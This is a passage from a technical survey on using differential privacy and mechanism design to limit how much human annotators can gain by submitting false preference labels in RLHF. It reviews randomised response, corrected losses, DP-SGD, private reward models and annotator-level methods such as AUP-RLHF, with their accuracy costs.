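This loss deters lying only if it exceeds what the annotator could gain through the shared model. That is plausible for regular users who rate responses in the course of their own work, but not for a contractor who never opens the assistant, or for the annotator in the previous section who stood to gain $50,000 for a company. A personal assistant also gives people less reason to care how the shared model treats them. Those who still want to distort the shared model will mostly want to change what other people see, and they may accept a worse assistant to do so.

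### Exact strategyproofness together with privacy

Xiao starts from a strategyproof mechanism and makes it private. The mechanism must depend only on how many people gave each possible report. The designer adds random noise to each count and runs the original mechanism on the noisy counts.

We can think of the noise as the reports of fictional extra participants. The original mechanism is strategyproof whatever those reports are, so nobody can gain by lying. This reasoning fails if a count becomes negative, because there can't be fewer than zero participants. Xiao therefore limits the noise to between −τ and τ and adds τ to every count so that none is negative. Replacing negative counts with zero is a common alternative, but Xiao couldn't show that it preserves strategyproofness.

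The number of fictional voters the method adds depends on the number of possible reports. For six rankings of three styles, with an overall ε of 0.2 and a δ of 0.00001, τ is about 134, so the method adds roughly 800 fictional voters. That would be a lot among 1,000 real voters but negligible among a million. However, an annotator who labels 20 pairs can submit any of 2^20 sets of labels, or about a million. The method would then add more than 250 million fictional annotators, far more than any project employs.

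Xiao's method also has to start from a strategyproof mechanism, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out most of the useful ones. For example, the method can make a median rule private, but it can't make a Borda count strategyproof.

*The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) uses payments to avoid both limits. As Pai and Roth explain, the exponential mechanism exactly maximises average welfare plus a bonus for spreading the probability over many outcomes. We can treat this bonus as the utility of one more participant, who cares only about randomness. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments for this enlarged group make honesty exactly optimal, and Huang and Kannan show how to keep the payments private too. But using payments means charging annotators, which is again awkward.

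### Paying people for reports that fit other people's data

A developer could instead pay annotators more when they are honest. Preferences usually have no answer key, but other people's answers contain some information about what an honest answer would look like. *Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2018) uses this idea to fit a linear model to data from people who may lie.

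In their setting, each person has features that the analyst can check, such as age, and a response that the analyst can't check, such as an answer to a survey question. The response is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and the weights are the same for everyone. The analyst splits people at random into two groups, estimates the weights separately in each group, and pays each person

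a − b × (p − 2pq + q²)

Here p is the response predicted for this person from the other group's data, and q is the prediction someone would make knowing only the general distribution of weights and this person's features and reported response. People don't know p in advance, but their expected payment is highest when q equals the value they expect for p. If the other group's estimate is right on average, an honest report makes q equal to that value. A lie that moves q away from it by some distance lowers the expected payment by b times the square of that distance.

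Ordinary differential privacy would prevent such payments from working. It would require each person's payment to stay almost the same whatever they reported, so the payment couldn't reward honesty. Cummings and colleagues therefore use joint differential privacy, under which a person's report may strongly affect what that person alone receives, but may barely affect what everybody else can see. Let M₋ᵢ(D) be everything the mechanism produces from the data D except person i's own payment. For every person i, every set S of possible results, and all datasets D and D′ that differ only in person i's data:

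P(M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S)

The same definition suits personalised models. An annotator's labels could freely shape their own assistant, as long as those labels had little effect on the shared model and on other people's assistants.

Privacy makes the payments less exact. In ordinary linear regression, one person can change the estimate without limit, so no fixed amount of noise can hide their data. Cummings and colleagues use ridge regression, which limits each person's effect by pulling the estimated weights towards zero. The resulting predictions are slightly wrong on average, so the best report is slightly false. This error shrinks as more people take part.

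They prove that honesty is then an approximate equilibrium for almost everyone, meaning that almost everyone can gain at most a tiny amount by lying if the others are honest. This is weaker than approximate strategyproofness, which holds whatever the others report. With n people, the possible gain is at most of order n^(−3/2+c), where c is a small positive constant that the analyst chooses. The total budget also falls towards zero as n grows.

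A scheme this cheap can't reward honesty much. Cummings and colleagues set b to n^(−3/2), or one millionth for 10,000 people, so the part of the payment that depends on honesty is smaller than the gain from lying that their equilibrium allows. The objection that every report is nearly optimal therefore applies here too, unless the analyst pays more than the minimum.

Zhu, Manseur and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression*, extend the approach to data with far more features than people, if only a few features matter. They again get an approximate equilibrium and a vanishing budget, but they need stronger assumptions about how quickly the harm from lost privacy shrinks with ε and how rare very sensitive people are. Some limit on sensitivity seems unavoidable, since Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive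 Individuals*, prove that, for a wide class of privacy preferences, no mechanism can truthfully buy data from people if there is no limit on how much they may value their privacy.

For annotators, the most doubtful assumption is that everyone's answers come from the same weights plus noise. If their tastes differ, someone who prefers shorter answers but knows that most people prefer longer ones can earn more by lying than by answering honestly. Adding checkable features that explain the differences, such as an annotator's profession or first language, would reduce this problem, but no list of features will explain every difference in taste.

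### Annotators who value their privacy

Some people lie to hide what they think rather than to change the result, because a label on a political or religious question can reveal a lot about the person who gave it. Suppose honesty improves the outcome for an annotator by 0.02 on average, and they value the privacy they would lose at 0.03. They will lie, even though both numbers are small. Chen and colleagues point out that differential privacy alone doesn't determine whether the gain from honesty is larger than the loss of privacy.

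They show that voting honestly can still be a voter's best choice in an election between two candidates. The mechanism draws a random whole number r, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|r|), and elects A if A's lead over B is at least r. It makes only the winner public. On average, the winner has at most 1/ε fewer supporters than the more popular candidate, however many people vote. At ε = 0.1, this limit is ten votes.

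Chen and colleagues assume that an outcome reveals little about a person, and so harms them little, if no report of theirs could have changed its probability much. Let F be the most that any outcome can harm a voter's privacy at a given ε. Voting honestly is best for anyone who values their candidate's victory at 2F or more. Suppose the random number and everyone else's votes are fixed. If this person's vote doesn't change the winner, the outcome is the same, and so is the harm to their privacy. If it does change the winner, voting honestly elects their candidate, which outweighs any difference in privacy.

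A smaller ε makes a vote less likely to matter, but it reduces the expected harm to privacy even faster, because F falls too. So for every voter who prefers one candidate, some ε is small enough to make honesty worthwhile.

This argument requires each person to care about any change their report makes to what the public sees. Xiao shows how the result can fail otherwise. Suppose the planner who places the facility also publishes the noisy counts of where people live. A false address then changes the counts, which people may not care about, but often leaves the facility where it was. In some cases, the expected loss from claiming a fixed address shrinks exponentially with the number of people while the loss of privacy from honesty doesn't shrink, so people who value their privacy will lie.

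A released language model is more like the published counts than like the name of a winner. Each label changes the model's weights slightly, mostly in ways that no annotator would notice or care about, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't cover this case. Chen and colleagues also assume that people trust whoever collects the reports. Noise that the developer adds after reading the labels doesn't protect an annotator who wants to hide their politics from the developer.

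### Whether a mild preference for honesty is enough

Many people would rather tell the truth if lying gains them almost nothing. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, give two reasons to expect honesty under approximate strategyproofness. Working out a profitable lie takes more effort than telling the truth, and lying is psychologically uncomfortable.

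Either reason is enough if it outweighs the possible gain. At ε = 0.1, an annotator will be honest if they value honesty at more than a twentieth of the difference between the best and worst model. Such a reason also removes the temptation to lie in the pricing example, where a lie never earned more than 0.6 cents. McSherry and Talwar's original argument therefore seems right for annotators with modest stakes and ordinary scruples. It fails for people with large stakes and for those who see nothing wrong in exaggerating for a good cause.

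Leung and Lui also show that verifying a small number of reports can make an approximately truthful mechanism exactly truthful. At ε = 0.1, checking one annotator in 20 would be enough if getting caught were as bad for an annotator as going from the best model to the worst. But Leung and Lui have in mind facts such as income and age. A developer can check whether an annotator noticed an arithmetic error, but not whether they really prefer the friendlier of two replies.

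A preference for honesty also doesn't make annotators read carefully. Nissim and colleagues mention that economists have used each person's small influence to explain free-riding, in which people leave others to pay for something everyone shares. A well-trained model is shared in this way. Suppose the best possible model is worth $200 more to an annotator than the worst. If ε is 0.1 for everything they contribute, labelling carefully instead of at random can raise the model's expected value to them by at most $10, whether they judge ten pairs or a thousand. One annotator among thousands has little influence even without differential privacy, but differential privacy guarantees that this motive for careful work stays weak, so pay and quality checks have to supply the rest.

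Careless answers given at random weaken the result without reversing it. If 70% of annotators prefer a to b but half of all annotators answer at random, the recorded share falls to 60%. The fitted lead falls from 0.85 to 0.41, and at β = 5 the trained policy outputs response a about 88% of the time instead of 98.6%. But careless answers are rarely that random. If annotators save time by always picking the longer response, the reward model will learn to favour length, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

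## Limiting the influence of one comparison: methods and their cost in accuracy

A developer can limit the influence of a false label by adding randomness to the labels before training, to the training itself, or to the choice of a response after training. These methods reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Researchers mostly protect one comparison, or only its label, so the ε in their experiments limits the gain from a single false label. Under the group bound, an annotator who falsifies many comparisons can gain more.

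### Flipping labels at random

The oldest method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to get honest answers to awkward survey questions. The clerk who sometimes misrecorded people's answers, in the proof that the bound on lying is tight, was using it. Applied to comparisons, it reverses each of the annotators' choices with probability

f = 1/(1 + e^ε)

which is 27% at ε = 1 and 47.5% at ε = 0.1. The result is an ordinary dataset of comparisons. Anything the developer does with it later is post-processing, so they can train on it as often as they like without weakening the guarantee.

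If the developer treats randomly flipped labels as real, the flips weaken the fitted scores just as careless random answers do. If 70% of annotators prefer a to b, the recorded share is about 59% at ε = 1 and 51% at ε = 0.1. For a single pair, the developer can undo this by subtracting the flip probability f from the recorded share and dividing by 1 − 2f. At ε = 1, (0.592 − 0.269)/0.462 gives back 0.70.

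Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, make the same correction for a whole reward model by changing the loss that training minimises. For each comparison, they use

corrected loss = (1 − f) × (loss if the recorded choice is right) − f × (loss if the opposite choice is right)

Suppose the annotator chose a. Let A be the ordinary loss for a comparison that a won, and B the loss for one that b won. With probability 1 − f, the label stays the same and the comparison adds (1 − f)A − fB to the total loss. With probability f, the label flips and the comparison adds (1 − f)B − fA. On average the B terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2f)A. This is the ordinary loss on the true label multiplied by a constant, so on average the flips don't change which scores fit best.

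Another option is to keep maximum likelihood but include the flips in the predicted probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound for this only when ε exceeds the largest possible lead between two responses, which rules out strong privacy guarantees. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) later proved a bound for a method of this kind at every positive ε, so the restriction probably comes from the earlier proof rather than the method.

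### How much data the flips cost

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the outputs of a pretrained language model's last hidden layer. They measure the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. With n comparisons, the corrected loss gives, apart from a small regularisation term,

error ≤ K × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √((d + ln(1/α))/n)

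with probability at least 1 − α. The factor K doesn't depend on ε or n, but it grows quickly with the largest possible lead. When annotators almost always choose the same response, their choices reveal little about the exact size of the lead.

Without privacy, the error also shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so the flips multiply the error by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). Keeping the same accuracy therefore requires multiplying the amount of data by the square of this factor.

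| ε | Labels flipped | Error grows by a factor of | Data needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20 | 400 times |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 4.1 | 17 times |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.3 | 1.7 times |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.001 | 1.001 times |

A project that would normally need 10,000 comparisons needs 47,000 at ε = 1 and four million at ε = 0.1.

The factor is also the reciprocal of the most anyone can gain by lying, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), so halving that maximum takes about four times as much data. Accuracy falls along with the gain from lying because flipping weakens honest and false labels equally. If labels are flipped with probability f, reporting b instead of a raises the chance that b is recorded by only 1 − 2f, whether or not the report is honest.

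A cleverer method can't avoid this cost if it must randomise each label before the developer sees it, a setting that computer scientists call the local model. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of any such method is at least of order

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)² × n)

For small ε this has the same dependence on ε and n as the square of their upper bound.

### What one false label actually changes

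The bound on what an annotator can gain by lying holds even if the developer publishes every recorded label. An annotator who cares only about the trained system can usually gain far less than the bound, because the flips in everyone else's labels also help hide that annotator's label.

Suppose 1,001 people vote between two responses, and 1,000 of them are evenly split. Without noise, the remaining voter decides the result. With randomised response, that voter's recorded label matters only if the other recorded labels tie after the flips, which happens about 2.8% of the time at ε = 1. Lying changes the voter's recorded label 46% of the time, so it raises the chance that the response they falsely chose wins by only 0.013, compared with a bound of 0.46. At ε = 0.1 the increase is 0.0013 and the bound is 0.05. But at ε = 8 there are so few flips that the lie still changes the winner 73% of the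 time.

A voter can gain the most when there is an exact tie, so the typical gain is even smaller. A developer who trusts this kind of calculation could choose ε = 1 and collect 4.7 times the data, instead of choosing ε = 0.1 and collecting 400 times the data, but they would give up a guarantee that holds however the labels are used.

However, dividing by 1 − 2f to correct for flips restores the average influence of false labels as well as honest ones. If 1,000 people label a pair, one lie moves the corrected share by 0.1 percentage points on average, whatever the value of ε. An annotator whose utility rises steadily with that share therefore gains as much from the lie as without flips. In that case, the large number of annotators keeps the gain small. The noise helps mainly when a small shift could cause a sudden change, as in a tied vote.

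### Adding noise once

In the central model, the developer sees the true labels and only has to make the final result insensitive to each one. Chowdhury and colleagues use objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the total loss before it is minimised and so shifts the fitted weights in a random direction.

The random pull needed at a given ε doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and δ is 0.00001, the pull's standard deviation along each feature is about 10 at ε = 1 and 99 at ε = 0.1. A single comparison pulls with a strength of at most 2, so at ε = 0.1 the random pull would overwhelm 100 comparisons but have little effect on 100,000.

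The error from privacy is then of order √d/(εn), ignoring logarithms and the factors for coverage and large leads, and it adds to the ordinary statistical error. Under randomised response with small ε, the error from privacy shrinks more slowly with n, as 1/(ε√n). Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the central model with the same dependence on n and ε. Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about d, and they leave open which is tight. In simulations with five features and 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, the ordinary estimator had the smallest error, followed by objective perturbation and then randomised response.

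The limit on what an annotator can gain by lying depends on ε and δ, not on where the noise is added, so the central model can give the same limit as randomised response with less loss of accuracy. However, annotators have to trust the developer to add the noise, whereas with randomised response their own devices could flip the labels.

### DP-SGD

Chowdhury and colleagues' privacy proof for objective perturbation covers only the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can find for a neural network. Developers normally use DP-SGD instead, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and calculates each one's gradient, a vector showing how to change the model's weights to reduce the loss on that example. It then moves the weights a short way along the average. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

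1. Calculate the gradient of each comparison in the batch separately.
2. Clip it: if it is longer than a chosen length C, shorten it to C without changing its direction.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the weights with the noisy average, then repeat with another batch.

Clipping limits how far one comparison can move the weights in a step, and added noise hides the influence that remains. Software adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and sets the noise level to reach the chosen ε and δ. The developer can publish the resulting weights.

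Clipping is particularly relevant to false votes. For a linear reward model, a comparison's gradient is the difference between the two responses' features, multiplied by the probability the model gave to the response the voter did not choose. If the model already scores response A 2 points above response B, this multiplier is 0.12 for an honest vote for A and 0.88 for a false vote for B. Clipping limits large gradients, so it tends to weaken unexpected votes, whether they are honest or false.

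In 2023, Fan Wu and colleagues built a private version of the whole RLHF pipeline that adds noise at every stage, including policy training. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe it as an adaptation of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Cho and Sun explain that adding noise to policy training is hard because the policy's gradient includes a division by the probability of the response. That probability can be tiny, so the gradient can be arbitrarily large, and frequent clipping then distorts the training.

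### Making only the reward model private

Cho and Sun's decoupled method, which adds noise only while training the reward model, avoids this problem. They freeze a pretrained language model and train a single layer of weights on its features. If the features have length at most L, no comparison's gradient can be longer than 2L. With the clipping threshold C set to 2L, clipping never shortens a gradient, so noise is the only source of distortion.

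Unlike a guarantee for labels alone, their guarantee also covers the prompt and responses, so it limits how much annotators who write their own prompts can steer a model through what they ask.

They measure the cost as the shortfall of the final policy on the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from the original model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

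β × (d/n + d/(n²ε²))

where β again sets how strongly training favours high scores. The first term is there without privacy, and the second is what privacy adds. Doubling the data halves the first and quarters the second. They are equal when n = 1/ε², which is only 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. With 100,000 comparisons and ε = 0.01, privacy would add about a tenth to the shortfall, while a lie could gain at most 0.005. Randomised response would need 40,000 times the data for the same limit.

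They also prove that no private method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of

the larger of d/n and the smaller of 1/(nε) and d/(n²ε²)

for a fixed β. The proof considers two possible sets of preferences that differ only on a rare kind of prompt. A good policy has to respond differently to the few comparisons that tell the two apart, but privacy prevents it from reacting strongly to any of them. Once n exceeds both d/ε and a multiple of d, this limit matches what Cho and Sun's method achieves, up to constants and logarithms.

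These rates are probably optimistic for a model with thousands of features. The constants get worse when the comparisons cover the features unevenly and some directions are rare. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that with feature vectors of limited length, the worst-covered direction gets at most about 1/d of the coverage. The actual loss of accuracy may therefore grow faster with d than the formula implies.

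Cho and Sun tested the method on Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, using 32,000 training comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot replies. They set δ to 0.00001 and measured how often each method gave the preferred response the higher score on 8,000 new comparisons.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
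| Private reward model and private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private direct preference optimisation (DPO) with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the top row uses the reward model's scores and the others use the probabilities that the trained policy gives to each response. The small change across the top row is more informative. Cho and Sun attribute it to a ceiling set by the frozen features, which suggests that noise reduced accuracy only slightly, even at ε = 0.5.

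At that value, a person can gain at most 0.24 by submitting one false comparison, which is a real but loose limit. They didn't test smaller values. Their theory implies that ε = 0.1 would reduce accuracy only slightly more with this much data, and testing that would be more useful for understanding incentives than another result at ε = 2.

In simulations with seven features, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1, the decoupled method's advantage depended on β. At β = 0.5, its average shortfall was 0.024, compared with 0.059 when both stages were private and 0.270 for private DPO. The last two were worse than leaving the original policy unchanged. At β = 2 with only 100 comparisons, private DPO had the smaller shortfall, 0.176 compared with 0.323 for the decoupled method, because strong policy training magnified errors in the private scores. With 1,000 comparisons, the decoupled method again had the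 smaller shortfall.

Gao and Yang use private reward models to create a dataset of artificial comparisons. They represent each real comparison as the difference between two text embeddings and privately sort these differences into clusters, which are meant to capture different kinds of taste. They then train one reward model per cluster with DP-SGD. For each of a set of public prompts, a language model generates several responses, and the reward model of a randomly chosen cluster selects the best and the worst to form a new comparison. Developers can train any system on these artificial comparisons with no further loss of privacy.

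With ε = 2, a Pythia-2.8B model trained on the artificial data had a win rate of 56.5% on HH-RLHF, as judged by GPT-4o, against 37.0% for training on the real data. Some of that improvement may come from better-written responses, so it doesn't show that privacy caused no loss of accuracy. At ε = 2, a person could still gain up to 0.76 by submitting a single false comparison.

### Randomised labels in language models

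Wu and colleagues study the usual RLHF objective with randomised labels. They fit a reward model that allows for the flips, lower each score by an allowance for uncertainty, and derive the policy from the result. They find that n flipped labels are worth about

((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² × n

unflipped ones. The shortfall is inversely proportional to this effective sample size, and for ε up to 1 they prove a lower bound with the same dependence on ε and n. The same factor appears in their algorithm for collecting new labels during training, but that algorithm needs too much computation for large models, so they tested only the version for a fixed dataset.

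In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on 38,821 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Its win rate on the test set was 53.8% before training, and private training changed it to 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. The formula helps to explain this pattern, since 38,821 labels are about as useful as 97 unflipped ones at ε = 0.1, 2,300 at ε = 0.5 and 22,500 at ε = 2. Setting ε = 0.1 would limit the gain from a lie to 0.05, but training at that setting did not improve the win rate.

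Ordinary DPO reached 70.4%. Wu and colleagues didn't report results for their own method without flips, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from privacy.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, got better results with a method for DPO. They noticed that reversing a label changes a comparison's gradient along only one direction, which depends on the text and not on the label. Let ψ be the probability that the current model gives to the opposite choice. An honest label pushes the model along this direction with strength ψ, and the reversed label pushes it with strength ψ − 1. Their method replaces ψ with

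- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, it therefore uses ψ + 0.58 about 73% of the time and ψ − 1.58 otherwise, which averages to ψ. In practice, the developer only has to multiply each comparison's loss by a random number.

Jiang and colleagues present this as an improvement on randomised response, which they call biased. But their update equals the randomised-response update with Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, divided by 1 − 2f. Their experiments compare it with uncorrected flipped labels, so they measure the benefit of the correction.

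They trained three models for one pass over HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 comparisons, and measured how often the model ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At ε = 1, the uncorrected flips scored one to three percentage points lower than the private results in the table. The formal limits on the gain from a single lie are 0.24 at ε = 0.5 and 0.46 at ε = 1. These limits are too loose to guarantee that someone with a strong motive to lie will be honest, although the real gain from changing one label among 161,000 would normally be tiny.

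Two details affect whether the guarantee covers an annotator's influence. Developers usually precede DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which uses the labels without any protection. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune equally on both responses, so this step doesn't depend on which one the annotator preferred. Their method also draws new random numbers each time it uses a comparison, so five passes at ε = 1 each would add up to ε = 5. Randomizing each label once and reusing the result would avoid this.

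DP-SGD did much worse in their tests. Even at ε = 16, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ranked only 55% of pairs correctly, against 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long. The theory favours adding noise centrally, but it assumes a small set of fixed features, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, about three billion here. Central noise therefore looks better for training a small layer on a frozen model. Randomising the labels looks better for training a whole network, provided that the prompts and responses need no protection.

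### Answers to a values survey

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, compare methods on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and gender. They took 94 questions, wrote 20 versions of each and trained models to predict the median answer. They measured the average distance between the prediction and the target as a fraction of the answer scale.

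On Qwen3.5-9B, the error without privacy was 0.092. The lowest error with randomised response was 0.089, at ε = 16. The exponential mechanism reached 0.129 at ε = 32, and DP-SGD reached 0.145 at ε = 512.8. Randomising the labels clearly beat DP-SGD, which had only 1,500 training examples to spread its noise over.

None of these values of ε meaningfully limits lying. With four possible answers, randomised response at ε = 16 changes a label less than once in two million times, so it almost certainly left all 1,500 unchanged. Qi and colleagues themselves make a similar point about ε = 9. On a second survey dataset, they report that training at ε = 1 raised the similarity between the model's answers and people's answers from 0.686 to 0.748, compared with 0.843 without privacy. Even ε = 1 allows a substantial gain from lying in the worst case.

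Their two label methods also protect different things. Randomised response changes the median after the researchers have calculated it, so its ε applies to the group's answer. The exponential mechanism chooses a label based on how many people gave each answer, so its ε applies to one respondent's answer to one question.

For incentives, this second kind of protection has an advantage that the experiment doesn't show. When many people answer the same question, a very small ε should reduce accuracy only slightly. For example, if 400 of 1,000 people choose the most popular answer and 300 choose the next, the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1 is about 150 times as likely to pick the most popular answer as the next. However, Qi and colleagues found that the error levelled off only at around ε = 10. The method's remaining disadvantage was that it picks the most popular answer, and models trained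 on the median did better.

### Adding noise when choosing a response

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and randomise its use. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to each score first. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, with scale

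σ = 2Δ/ε

where Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score. Picking the highest noisy score is then equivalent to running the exponential mechanism on the N responses. As N grows, the result approaches the usual RLHF target policy with β = 1/σ.

The noise can be useful in its own right. A reward model makes mistakes, and the response with the highest score among thousands is often one that the model has overrated. Noise makes the choice less dependent on small differences in score, and so on those mistakes. Too much noise wastes the information in the scores. Jain and colleagues calculate that the best compromise is σ = e/√C, where e is the reward model's typical error and C measures how rarely the original model writes the kind of response the developer wants. The noise needed for privacy is no larger than this when

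ε ≥ 2Δ√C / e

Above this threshold, privacy requires no extra noise, because a developer who wanted the best responses would add at least as much anyway. The guaranteed loss is then within a constant factor of the best possible. This result assumes normally distributed errors and a very large number of candidates. With e = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the threshold is about 0.8.

An ε of 0.8 limits the gain through one response to 0.38. Reaching ε = 0.1 with no further loss of accuracy would require a Δ of about 0.012, so a developer has to limit each person's effect on the scores before this method can give a strong guarantee with little loss of accuracy. Jain and colleagues take Δ as given. A developer also can't check the threshold exactly, because C is unknown. A second algorithm, which rejects responses whose noisy scores are too low, uses one setting to prevent overrating and another to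 provide privacy.

In experiments on school mathematics problems, adding noise to best-of-N selection improved accuracy when the reward model was weak and slightly reduced it when the reward model was better. With the weak reward model and 4,096 candidates, ordinary best-of-N made Phi-3-Mini-Instruct's accuracy 5.2% lower than that of a single response, while noisy selection made it 0.3% higher. With the better reward model, ordinary selection raised accuracy by 7.6% and noisy selection by 6.9%.

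Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget. In one test, Jain and colleagues allowed a total ε of 50 over a series of questions. A total that large gives no useful protection against someone who studies all the answers together.

Writing more responses weakens the privacy guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily increase what an annotator can gain by lying. If an annotator's utility is the average of how much they like each response, their gain from lying is the average of their gains on the individual responses, so it can't exceed the limit for one response, however many the system writes. At ε = 0.8 per response, that limit is 0.38 of the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. This reasoning fails if utility depends on a pattern across many responses, as it would for a company that profits only once the system recommends its product more often than a rival's. The ε values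 for separate responses then add up, and a total ε of 50 would put practically no limit on the company's gain.

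## Limiting the influence of one person who gives many comparisons

Most of the methods in the previous section protect a single comparison, but an annotator who labels 100 pairs can falsify all 100 answers. At ε = 0.1 per label, the group bound for that person is ε = 10, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

Annotator-level DP avoids this by redefining neighbours as datasets that differ only in one person's contributions, however many there are. At an annotator-level ε of 0.1, a person can gain at most about 0.05, whether they falsify one label or thousands.

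Little of the work on private RLHF limits the influence of one person who gives many comparisons. Jiang and colleagues leave this for future research. Cho and Sun protect one interaction at a time because they have chatbot users in mind, such as a patient who asks about treatment for Parkinson's disease, rather than people who label data for a living.

The most direct attempt is by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They consider n annotators who each label m comparisons, and treat the prompts and responses as public. A training method satisfies annotator-level label DP if the usual (ε, δ) inequality holds for all pairs of datasets that differ only in one annotator's labels. This covers any lie a person tells through their labels, but not influence through prompts that annotators write themselves.

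### Why flipping labels works badly

Randomised response can meet this definition if the developer divides ε equally among a person's m labels and randomises each one using ε/m. With ε = 0.1 and 100 labels per person, each recorded label then matches the annotator's real choice only 50.025% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues combine these flips with the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues and show that the distance between the fitted and true weights is, apart from constants and a factor for coverage, at most

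(e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1) × √(d/(nm))

where d is the number of features. When ε/m is small, this is about (2/ε) × √(dm/n), so the error grows as people contribute more. Each label retains about ε/(2m) of its original signal, so all m labels from one person together retain about ε/2, however many there are. The random variation from the flips, meanwhile, grows with √m. With 100 labels per person, the error is ten times what the developer would get by keeping one label from each annotator and deleting the other 99.

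This comparison overstates the error of randomised response, because dividing ε by m is only necessary when δ is zero. With a δ of 0.00001, the exact formula for combining private steps allows an ε of about 0.0033 per label instead of 0.001, which makes the error about three times smaller. The error is still about three times as large as it would be if only one label per person were kept.

### How AUP-RLHF works

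Zhang and colleagues propose AUP-RLHF, which leaves the labels unchanged and adds noise during training. It modifies user-wise DP-SGD, the name Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) use in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* for an annotator-level version of DP-SGD. User-wise DP-SGD averages the gradients from one person's examples, clips the average to a maximum length C and adds noise in proportion to C. Someone with 1,000 labels can therefore move the weights no further in one step than someone with ten.

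AUP-RLHF tries to get by with less noise. If annotators have similar tastes, their average gradients should also be similar, because averaging over m labels removes most of the chance variation. The remaining spread is proportional to 1/√m. Noise that hides the difference between one typical annotator and another can then be much smaller than noise that hides the largest gradient anyone could produce. The procedure comes from Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*. Each training step works as follows:

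1. Draw a random batch of annotators and average the gradients of each person's comparisons, which gives one vector per person.
2. For each person, count how many people in the batch have a vector within a distance τ of theirs. Average these counts and add noise. If the result is below about 80% of the batch, stop training.
3. For each person, count how many vectors lie within 2τ of theirs. Drop anyone who is close to fewer than half of the batch and keep anyone who is close to at least two thirds. In between, keep people at random, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1.
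4. Average the vectors that remain and add Gaussian noise in proportion to τ.
5. Update the weights with the noisy average.

In a batch of 60, a person with 29 close matches is removed, a person with 40 stays, and a person with 35 has an even chance of staying. The gradual rule matters for strategic behaviour because, with a sharp cutoff, one annotator could push many others out of the batch at once by changing their own labels. Under the gradual rule, one person's lie changes anyone else's count by at most 1, and so changes their chance of staying by at most 0.1 in a batch of this size.

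With all n annotators in the batch and T steps, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about τ√T/(nε), ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues invert one of their noise formulas, which wrongly implies that stronger privacy needs less noise. The formula in Asi and Liu correctly has ε in the denominator.

The full algorithm divides the annotators into separate groups of increasing size and runs the procedure on each in turn, starting from the weights the previous run produced. Each person's labels are used in only one run, so ε doesn't add up across groups.

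### A worked comparison

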